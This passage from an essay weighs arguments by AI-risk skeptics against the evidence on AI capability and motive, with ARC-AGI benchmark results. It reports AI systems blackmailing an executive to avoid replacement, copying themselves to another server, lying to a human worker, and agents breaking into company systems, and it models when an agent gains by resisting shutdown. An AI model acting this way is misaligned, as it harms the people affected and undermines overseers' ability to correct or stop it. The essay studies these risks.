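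The remaining sense of autonomy is freedom from human involvement. Chollet said in 2024 that no machine had this kind of autonomy, if only because every machine needs a power supply that people maintain. This is true, but it helps only when people know which machine to unplug. In *P(doom)*, written after that summer's cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) noted that people can turn such systems off once they find them. But he added that OpenAI and Anthropic operate at such a scale that they can apparently be unaware of what their systems are doing. Still, he does not think we are anywhere close to an agent deciding to break into a company's core systems and copy itself to other hardware to survive.

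The claim that someone must deliberately engineer the danger therefore looks wrong for serious autonomous harm. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems even though OpenAI had not built anything like SkyNet. The claim may still hold for a lasting escape or a takeover, since nobody has yet seen a commercial agent do either.

### What he has said since

In November 2024 Chollet discussed AI safety and regulation on another podcast, Machine Learning Street Talk. The show's summary in MLST's *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (2024) gives much the same view as the Mindscape interview. He argued that intelligence is a tool for turning information into useful models, and that what matters is how people choose to use it, since it is not dangerous in itself. He also said that the language models of the time had "near-zero intelligence", and treated developing AGI as a scientific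 challenge rather than a religious quest.

Chollet's expectations about timing have changed more. In March 2026 he forecast AGI by about 2030. If he is right, his argument that nothing leads to AGI will hold for only a few more years. His case would then rest entirely on goals and autonomy. Following his advice to postpone planning until AGI begins to appear would also mean starting to plan very soon.

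Chollet helped review ARC Prize's September 2026 post on Astra before it was published. The post describes the model as a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading systems can do, but does not call it AGI. It says little about safety beyond a footnote reporting no evidence that Astra tried to escape the restricted environment where it ran its code during one set of tests. ARC Prize also wrote that it was exploring how to test for recursive self-improvement. Chollet had dismissed the explosive form of this process in 2017.

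In October, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revived Chollet's older complaint that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years. That complaint concerns the direction of research, not danger. Since Astra's release, Chollet does not appear to have said publicly whether the model has changed his mind about the risk of catastrophe.

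## Do other skeptics doubt the ability or the motive?

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and now teaches at Stanford, compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite (Lehmann 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). A dog may be harmless because it has no teeth, which corresponds to capability skepticism, or because it has no wish to bite anyone, which corresponds to goal skepticism. Chollet and most other well-known skeptics rely on both arguments, often in the same interview.

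Capability skepticism about a kind of AI system no longer holds once such systems become capable enough to escape human control. Greater ability alone does not refute goal skepticism. That view depends partly on how developers train AI systems and what people use them for, so it could fail if someone trained a system to cause harm.

### Doubts about ability

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He said so at an event in Seoul on October 12, 2026, which 박 (2026) covered in Korean in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that outside mathematics and software development, AI only reproduces knowledge that people have already built up. He wants a new kind of system that understands its surroundings and predicts what comes next, so that robots can do tasks they weren't trained for.

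LeCun's exception for software matters because an agent would escape onto other computers by writing and running software. His own company, AMI Labs, is also trying to build the more adaptable kind of AI, and if it succeeds, he will need another reason to think AI is safe. In Seoul, he argued that AI improves gradually, so no system with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and rule over people. Like Chollet's argument about slow progress, this suggests that people will have more time, but not that there is a limit to how capable AI can become.

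Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and professor emeritus at Berkeley, is skeptical of superintelligence. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he summarized Hinton as reasoning that scientists have worked out how the brain learns, that engineers can reproduce it in silicon and copy it many times, and that combining what all the copies learn will produce exponential growth. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. That seems too strong for the copying step, since companies routinely run many copies of one model. The claims about the brain and exponential growth are much easier to doubt. But Jordan's objection applies only to superintelligence, and an agent might cause a loss of control without being superintelligent.

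Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives more detailed evidence in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. "Jagged" means that AI systems do extremely well on some problems and fail at others that people would consider similar. In one word problem from a study by Apple researchers, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis is irrelevant and the answer is 190, yet adding details like this made several models perform much worse. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". She thinks part of the reason is that people learn by exploring the world and intervening in it, while a language model starts out by passively predicting text.

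This is good evidence against assuming that a model with one human skill has the related ones. It is weaker evidence of safety, because a model that is weak at one skill can be strong at another. A model that gets the kiwi problem wrong may still be excellent at finding flaws in software, which matters far more for an agent trying to escape.

### Doubts about motive

Kaplan mainly doubts the motive. He said the public fears that systems will come alive, realize that people are exploiting them and decide to wipe out humanity, and he called this "complete and absolute nonsense". Jordan similarly dismissed as science fiction the idea that agents have become self-aware and want to destroy humans. Both are rejecting a motive something like resentment. Kaplan still considers agents a different matter from chatbots, and thinks cybersecurity and product liability deserve real concern.

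In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, "Don't Fear the Terminator", LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued more generally that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives. They saw no reason for AI to share them, since it did not evolve by natural selection. In October 2026, LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents behind that summer's break-ins were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the restricted environments meant to contain the agents. If he is right, the agents had no goals of their own. But then safety depends on people asking for the right things and building good sandboxes, and LeCun thinks many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

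Mitchell doubts both the ability and the motive. She writes that a language model has no "self-generated desires or motivations", and in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) she compares chatbots with Sora, a program that generates videos. Nobody worries that Sora will try to avoid being switched off to finish a video. Mitchell thinks people suspect chatbots of a survival instinct only because chatbots use language so well.

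The comparison suits chatbots better than agents, which may work through many steps and run into obstacles. Mitchell also conceded that if people let these systems loose with access to a bank account, the effects could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing". An agent that empties the account while acting out a story does the same damage as one that wants the money. Her doubts that AI systems have desires therefore give little reason to think they are safe from causing serious harm autonomously.

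Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist interviewed by the same magazine, goes further. He argues that to care about survival, a system needs something like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and fall apart unless the system keeps maintaining them. A language model's output doesn't affect whether the model continues to exist. Di Paolo thinks a machine that really cared would put its own existence ahead of its users' tasks, and might refuse to go to Mars because the trip was too risky.

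That may be a good account of caring, but an agent can protect itself without caring, just as a chess program defends its king well without caring about it. The risk of loss of control depends on whether the agent acts to keep itself running, whatever the reason.

### Doubts about power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't fit neatly into either group. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. In their account, loss of control happens in two steps. Greater capability gives AI systems more power, and the systems then use that power against human interests. Many safety researchers expect the first step and concentrate on alignment, which here means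 making powerful systems act as their developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block the first step by limiting each system to the access it needs, monitoring it, and adding automatic cut-offs.

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly doubt the opportunity, one of the three factors that Bengio and colleagues consider necessary for loss of control. They also have some doubts about ability, predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

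On motive, they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero and that research could settle the question. In early 2025, for instance, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on a collision course or not, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is different because no measurement today can establish whether it will happen.

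Narayanan and Kapoor think companies would catch a dangerously literal-minded AI early. If a robot told to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it a more important job. Narayanan and Kapoor expect every system to have to prove itself this way, in situations with gradually higher stakes.

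This works only if the early situations both reveal the problem and contain the damage. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, before a system is widely deployed. They said they had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity because they had underplayed jaggedness.

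They still think the incidents support their view that danger grows gradually, since the public learned of the agents' misbehavior while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. That is a fair reading of events so far, but it becomes less reassuring if agents get better at hiding their tracks, because early trials would then reveal less.

### A skeptic who expects disaster

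Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, is skeptical of language models' capabilities but still considers AI dangerous. He doubts that language models will become the AI that takes over the world. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a 2022 series, and *Foom & Doom*, a pair of 2025 essays, he expects the main danger to come from a different kind of AI that learns by principles similar to those of the human brain. It would keep learning from its own experience and work out things that no training text had explained. Byrnes thinks that once researchers find the method, such systems could go from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly, without enormous computing power.

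Byrnes is also pessimistic about the motives of brain-like AIs. Language models learn much of their behavior, including ordinary decency, by imitating people. A brain-like AI would learn its goals mostly from a reward signal its programmers wrote. People have inborn social drives that make most of them care about others, but nobody understands these drives well enough to write them into a program. Byrnes expects an AI without them to be something like a ruthless sociopath.

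LeCun and Byrnes agree that language models lack something important and that another kind of system will have it. LeCun published a design for such a system in 2022, with built-in drives that its designers would choose. Byrnes replied in 2023 that the design did not explain which drives would make the system safe. They disagree about motive, so further proof that language models are limited would not settle their disagreement.

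### Why a harmless goal may not stay harmless

The main reply to goal skepticism is that an AI system can have a dangerous motive without anyone giving it a dangerous goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took special care, because it can't win games while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that whatever an agent is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps its present goal and has more resources. This idea is known as instrumental convergence, as AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* explains. Bostrom's famous example is an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, which takes over the world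 to get the materials.

Kaplan's objection to resentful machines doesn't apply to the paperclip argument, because the paperclip maker has no grudge against humanity. LeCun's point about evolution doesn't apply either, because the machine would try to keep running for the sake of its task, not out of instinct. Hinton told Quanta Magazine that a sufficiently intelligent agent will work out that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. He repeated the warning in September 2026, according to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). Hinton said the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", not our well-being.

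The argument also doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives less weight to recursive self-improvement than some other writers do and concentrates on power-seeking itself. The argument still requires an agent that makes plans and understands the world well enough to see that power would help.

Mitchell rejects this whole line of reasoning because she thinks it misunderstands intelligence. She points out that if you ask her for a cup of coffee, she doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources or making sure that nobody can stop her.

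A simple calculation shows how far her example reaches. Suppose an agent cares only about finishing its task, which is worth *V* to it. People will interrupt the task with probability *s*, and the agent can prevent this at a cost of *c*. Resisting is worthwhile if

*s* × *V* > *c*

Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 to the agent (*V*) and resisting interruption takes away 0.05 (*c*). If the chance that someone interrupts a trip for coffee is 1 in 1,000, resisting gains the agent 0.001, which is less than *c*. But if the task takes six months and there is a 40 percent chance that people will stop it, resisting gains 0.4, which is eight times *c*. Mitchell is right about the coffee, but the argument is more worrying for long tasks that someone may well want to stop.

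People also have reasons not to fight off everyone who interrupts them, such as respect for others and fear of punishment, and these raise *c* in the calculation. If developers train an agent to treat overriding its users as very bad, say *c* = 10, the agent never gains by resisting, because *s* × *V* cannot be more than 1. Goal skepticism is correct about any system for which *c* stays high enough. Whether it stays high in situations that training did not cover is an empirical question, and a more capable agent may be able to resist at a lower *c*.

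Few people who worry about loss of control think power-seeking is inevitable. A contributor to the online discussion *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* says that expecting it in every sufficiently advanced system means believing alignment is impossible even in principle, which very few people believe. The disagreement is about how likely developers are to solve alignment before they build systems capable enough for it to matter.

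Another reply to goal skepticism is that users give agents goals and autonomy every day. Quanta Magazine corrects a popular story in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to get past a test meant to keep out robots. Researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it a false name and a credit card, and dealt with the website on its behalf, so the model did not invent the plan. But when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it made up a visual impairment as an excuse, which served the goal people had given it.

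The magazine concludes that there is no reason to fear AI systems tricking or destroying people to avoid shutdown, "unless, of course, we tell them to". That exception is large because people can give an agent a reason to stay running without mentioning survival.

### The blackmail experiment

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether such reasons lead to harmful behavior. Its researchers had 16 models from several companies manage email at a fictional firm. In the best-known version, the model's instructions included the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that the firm was changing direction, that an executive named Kyle planned to replace the model at five o'clock that afternoon, and that Kyle was having an affair. Nobody suggested blackmail, but the model could send emails without approval.

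Most of the models used the affair to threaten Kyle in at least some runs, and several did so in most of them:

| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The researchers then varied the story. Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement but no conflict over goals. Explicit instructions not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it. In a related scenario, models could leak secret documents to a competitor, but none did when the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat.

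The obvious objection is that the scenario was contrived. The researchers had deliberately closed off gentler ways for the model to pursue its goal, and they mentioned the affair and the shutdown almost side by side in a small set of emails. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might well continue the story as one. Anthropic acknowledged these problems and said that it had seen no such behavior in real use. Quanta Magazine makes a similar complaint about an experiment by Apollo Research, an AI testing organization, in which a chatbot copied itself to another server. Apollo had instructed the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost", and an email explained how it might make the copy.

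Anthropic checked how much the artificial setup mattered by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 percent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. This makes it hard to argue that the models misbehaved only because they recognized a test. The experiment doesn't measure how often a model would do this in an ordinary office, where such a convenient opportunity for blackmail is rare.

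The experiment counts against the claim that models cause harm only when told to. It is not evidence of fluid intelligence, since blackmail over an affair is a common plot and the models' training data surely included many examples of it. This makes the result more troubling for anyone who treats a lack of fluid intelligence as a safeguard, because the models took a harmful step toward an assigned goal using a familiar method.

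### Whether the two defenses support each other

Someone who believes both that AI is not capable enough to cause a loss of control and that it would not try even if it were seems to have two reasons to think AI is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that upcoming systems have a 20 percent chance of being capable enough, and that a capable system has a 10 percent chance of trying. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent.

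The second number is hard to estimate from today's systems. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, a system needs some ability before it can see that staying on would help it, so weak systems may behave well partly because they are weak. If the chance that an able system would try is really 50 percent, the danger is 10 percent. Ability could also make systems safer, since a smarter robot would understand that "as quickly as possible" does not mean robbing the store. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on how developers train the system.

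If present AI systems are too weak to threaten human control, the fact that they haven't taken over is little evidence that they lack the motive. A skeptic can consistently claim that AI lacks both the ability and the motive, but the claim about motive matters mostly once systems have the ability, and only then is it really tested.

Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that AI takeover is unlikely for now because agents are much less reliable than they are capable, but he does not expect that gap to last. It could close fairly soon, so researchers have good reason to study AI systems' motives while the systems are still too weak to take over.

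The last column of this table gives the evidence that would most weaken each person's argument, whether or not they have said it would change their mind.

| Person | Doubts the ability? | Doubts the motive? | What should change their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Yes, for current AI, except in mathematics and software | Yes | Agents that defeat well-built sandboxes to do something nobody asked for |
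| Michael I. Jordan | Yes, for superintelligence | Yes | AI that improves rapidly by pooling what its copies learn |
| Jerry Kaplan | For chatbots, but less so for agents | Yes | Agents that undermine human control while doing an ordinary job |
| Melanie Mitchell | Yes, because AI generalizes poorly | Yes | Reliable success on unfamiliar tasks, and resource-seeking in experiments without leading instructions |
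| Narayanan and Kapoor | Only in part; they mainly doubt that AI will gain enough power | They consider the danger unproven | Serious harm without earlier warning signs, or agents that outpace methods of control |
| Steven Byrnes | Yes, for language models | No, for brain-like AI | Language models that keep learning as people do, or a proven way to make brain-like AI care about people |

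## Do today's AI systems still lack fluid intelligence?

The skeptical argument's first premise is that AI systems lack fluid intelligence. Chollet designed his ARC-AGI tests to measure this ability, so they are the most direct check of that premise. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 of games. AI systems did very badly on each version when it was new. By November 2026, the best systems scored above 95 percent on all three.

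### Puzzles and games

In an ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver sees a few colored grids, each shown before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the changes and apply it to a new grid. In one of the original public puzzles, green lines run across a black background. Black areas that the lines completely enclose turn yellow, while areas with a gap in the border stay black. The solver isn't told anything about borders or filling in, and the next puzzle will have a different rule.

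People find most of these puzzles easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, two people who tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two members of the general public without training. ARC Prize publishes record scores only for hidden puzzles, because a model may have seen the public ones during training.

ARC-AGI-3 gives the player much less information. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI player receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colors and a list of legal actions, but no explanation of the rules or the goal. In the public game ls20, the player moves a small block around a maze. Crossing certain tiles changes a symbol in the corner of the screen, and the block can leave only when that symbol matches the one at the exit. Every move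 uses up energy. A new player has to discover all of this by moving around and watching what happens. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* page describes the older puzzles as tests of "passive fluid intelligence" and the games as tests of adapting on the fly.

The scoring compares the player with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the player needs *a* actions, the player's score for that level is

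(*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1

BestHub's *Humans Achieve 100% While Top AI Models Score Below 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example in which a person finishes in 10 steps and an AI system needs 100, so the system scores 1 percent. The final score is an average across levels and games, so a low score can mean that a system failed most levels or that it finished them but took far more steps than a person would.

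The baseline is also demanding. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent. Someone who finished every level with 44 percent more actions than the baseline would get about that score, since 1/1.44² is 0.48.

### Six years of scores

OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2020, and its successor GPT-4o solved about 5 percent in 2024. Models had grown vastly larger over those four years, so the small gain seemed to support Chollet's view that they were storing answers rather than working them out. In December 2024, OpenAI tested o3, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with about 170 times as much computing.

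ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, set reasoning models back to a few percent. It lasted about a year. IntuitionLabs reports that a system from the company Poetiq reached 54 percent in December 2025 and that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reached 83.3 percent in March 2026. That same month ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, on which the best leading model scored 0.51 percent. ARC Prize lists these results for later models:

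| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| October 17 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

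Some of the progress came from better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out its own equations for reflections. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

The table also shows why the term "AI systems" is too broad for the premise. A year and a half after puzzles of the second kind had stumped every model, DeepSeek's model does well on the puzzles but very badly on the games. In October, a skeptic could have correctly said that many widely used systems still failed ARC-AGI-3.

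But the ability has spread beyond the largest companies. ARC Prize also runs contests in which entries must work offline on limited hardware, and it announced this year's results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25 percent on hidden puzzles, compared with 24.03 percent for the previous year's winner. The winning entry for ARC-AGI-3, by Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 percent. All the winning programs are open source.

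### Why memory changes the score

The ARC-AGI-3 scores above 90 percent in the table come with a condition. They used a "provider adapter", a harness that keeps a model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the conversation when it grows long. ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The same models do considerably worse with it:

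| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result puzzled OpenAI's researchers, who explained the gap in July. The official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. It kept Sol's moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again after each action. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, so Sol no longer had a record of its earlier attempts.

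A person playing ls20 this way might discover on move 12 that a certain tile changes the symbol. On move 13, they would have only a list of their first 12 moves, with no explanation of why they were heading for that tile.

The researchers changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other replaced deleting old material with "compaction", in which the model summarizes the conversation so far and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI already used both settings in its ordinary products.

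Memory seems to matter even more than extra thinking. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". That was 34 points more than it scored with the standard harness and maximum effort.

Constantin also warns against a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, since Sol did not have the adapter. On Hacker News, the commenter intenex quoted the published scorecard's estimate that Sol would have reached about 30 percent with the newer harness. A fair comparison still shows a large improvement, from roughly 30 percent for Sol to 99.9 percent for Astra with the newer harness, or from 7.8 to 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's harness.

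### Does the memory belong to the system?

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts a harness as fair if it uses general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for the test. He rejects harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. This follows from his definition of intelligence, which doesn't count what a developer has built in.

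Schema, a harness built by Zeng and colleagues, shows how much harness design can matter. It has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use the program to plan its moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the same public games where it had scored 13.3 and 38.3 percent. Part of that result is due to the designers, who chose the method and could study the public games. When the model scored below 80 on a game, they also let it replay the game with more reasoning effort and kept the better score.

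For risk assessment, the system is the model and its harness together. Companies deploy agents with a harness, usually the best one they have, and defenders have to deal with whatever the two can do together. People with severe amnesia can live fairly independent lives with a good notebook, and it would be odd to judge their abilities without it. The standard-harness score is still useful as a warning about the next upgrade, because it shows how much ability a model might gain from software that anyone can write.

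Even without the adapter, the leading models score well above the estimated human average of 48 percent. So if Chollet's tests measure fluid intelligence, the best AI systems of late 2026 do not lack it. A skeptic can still argue that the tests leave out something important.

### Learning that lasts, and learning from little

One thing today's AI systems may still lack is learning that lasts after a task ends. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that reached 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 using a freely available model and a single graphics card. The agent tests its ideas about a game with short bursts of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts to files. Nothing it learns from a game changes the model itself, so if somebody deletes the files, the agent loses what it learned.

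A person who plays a game for a week improves in ways they could never write down. Current AI agents have to store their lessons in words or code, which works well for the rules of a maze but probably less well for judging a colleague's mood. Developers can build in more lasting lessons by training the model further, but that happens separately from the agent's own work. Byrnes expects the dangerous kind of AI to keep learning from its own experience, which is partly a point about this difference between how people and current agents learn. Still, an agent can use what it has learned for months if its files last that long.

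A second gap concerns how much experience a system needs to acquire a skill. Chollet's formula lowers a system's score for what it already knew, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions within the game. A model that has practiced on a million similar games scores the same as one that has never seen a game if both take the same number of moves. Hiding the games prevents a model from memorizing solutions, but its developer can still train it on games of the same general type.

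Experiments with small models suggest that much of a model's score on ARC puzzles comes from advance preparation. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small model from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, which took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model scored 44 percent on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers learning from few examples the most important problem in AI today. Faisal mentions a larger model, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2, still far behind the leading systems.

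A program can solve some of the puzzles without any learned knowledge. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program that has no neural network and searches for the simplest rule that fits the examples. It solves 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. They see this as a modest form of fluid intelligence, though it could also be a sign that well-organized search is enough to solve some of the puzzles.

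By Chollet's definition, today's models may be much less intelligent than their scores suggest, because they needed so much preparation. This is a serious point about how AI compares with the human mind, but it has less bearing on what a finished model can do, since the training is complete before anyone puts the model to work. The need for so much preparation would matter mainly in a domain where developers had little data to train on.

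### Open-ended tasks

In May 2026, when the best models still scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3's games, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* called the test a "lowest common denominator across novelty, ambiguity, planning, and adaptation" and argued that real tasks place the same demands on agents. If so, agents that improve at the games should also improve at real tasks.

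The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) was more cautious in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world built from symbols, and Astra appeared to make them. In one game it kept a shorthand record of the level, the direction a central hub was facing and the length of each moving part, and used this to plan. Marcus noted that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance, and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build and use such models. But he wrote that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He thought Astra would do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

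There is good reason to expect this. A game shows clearly when a level is over, and the player can usually try again. A conference organizer gets no signal that the room is too small, and may not find out until the day itself unless they notice the problem on their own. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, provides some support for Marcus's view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that it solves extremely hard problems but often struggles to understand what the user wanted.

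Marcus wrote his assessment on the day ARC Prize published Astra's scores, and he called it very tentative. His prediction is about how often agents will fail in open-ended work, and an agent that fails often may still adapt well at other times.

### Simple questions and poor eyesight

AI systems also make mistakes that hardly any attentive person would make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that differ only in details. A model counted as reliable on a group only if it answered all four questions correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

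The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but were reliable on only 85.8 percent of the groups on average. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 percent on single tries and was reliable on 92.4 percent of groups. If its mistakes had occurred at random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). This suggests that Astra's mistakes are mostly concentrated in a few blind spots, where it gets the same questions wrong nearly every time.

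Most of the gaps are visual. Across the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, 73 percent of wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging which way something pointed. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that people can easily answer. The ARC-AGI-3 results don't contradict this, because models receive each game screen as text. Poor vision is a much bigger handicap for a robot, or for an agent that works by looking at a screen, than for an agent that works by typing commands.

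A less common type of mistake is closer to what Chollet has in mind, because the model relied on past experience when it needed to notice something new. In 8 percent of wrong answers, it solved the familiar version of a problem instead of the one it was given. For instance, it gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle after someone had changed a crucial detail.

But people do less well on the test than its title suggests. Kelly and colleagues chose questions because earlier models had failed them, and kept only those that at least three out of four people had solved. A single person still got just 90.8 percent of the original questions right. People have fluid intelligence without being perfectly reliable, so unreliability can't show that a system lacks it.

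### Open problems in mathematics

The strongest evidence that AI can handle novelty comes from open problems in mathematics, because a model can't have read an answer that nobody has found. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question from the 1970s about networks of points and lines. The conjecture is that if no single line holds two parts of a network together, you can choose a set of loops that covers every line exactly twice. The same model scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and the contrast between the two results was one reason OpenAI suspected that the harness had lowered the score.

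In the autumn, OpenAI produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, for the case where an outside force acts on the fluid. That same autumn, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Faisal, ARC Prize connected these proofs with ARC-AGI-3 because both require a system to set goals, plan, remember and explore.

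A skeptic can answer that the proofs show skill and persistence more than fluid intelligence, because a problem without a known solution may still be solvable with known methods. Mathematicians have published a huge number of techniques, and a model knows more of them than any person does. It can try one combination after another and use a proof checker to find out whether a proof works. Faisal's summary of ARC Prize's view fits this account, because it credits AI with working "exhaustively" through problems that people have stated in formal terms.

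This explains part of the success, but probably not all of it. There are too many possible proofs for any computer to find a long one by trying them blindly, so a solver has to pick out the few promising directions. For the Riemann hypothesis, generations of excellent mathematicians with many of the same techniques had failed to find a direction that worked. A solver needs fluid intelligence when no ready method exists, and if one existed for these problems, nobody had noticed it.

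The proofs, like the games, are limited as evidence because success is easy to recognize. They are excellent evidence that AI can deal with novelty in such cases, but weaker evidence about cases where nobody can say what success would look like.

### Do the tests keep moving?

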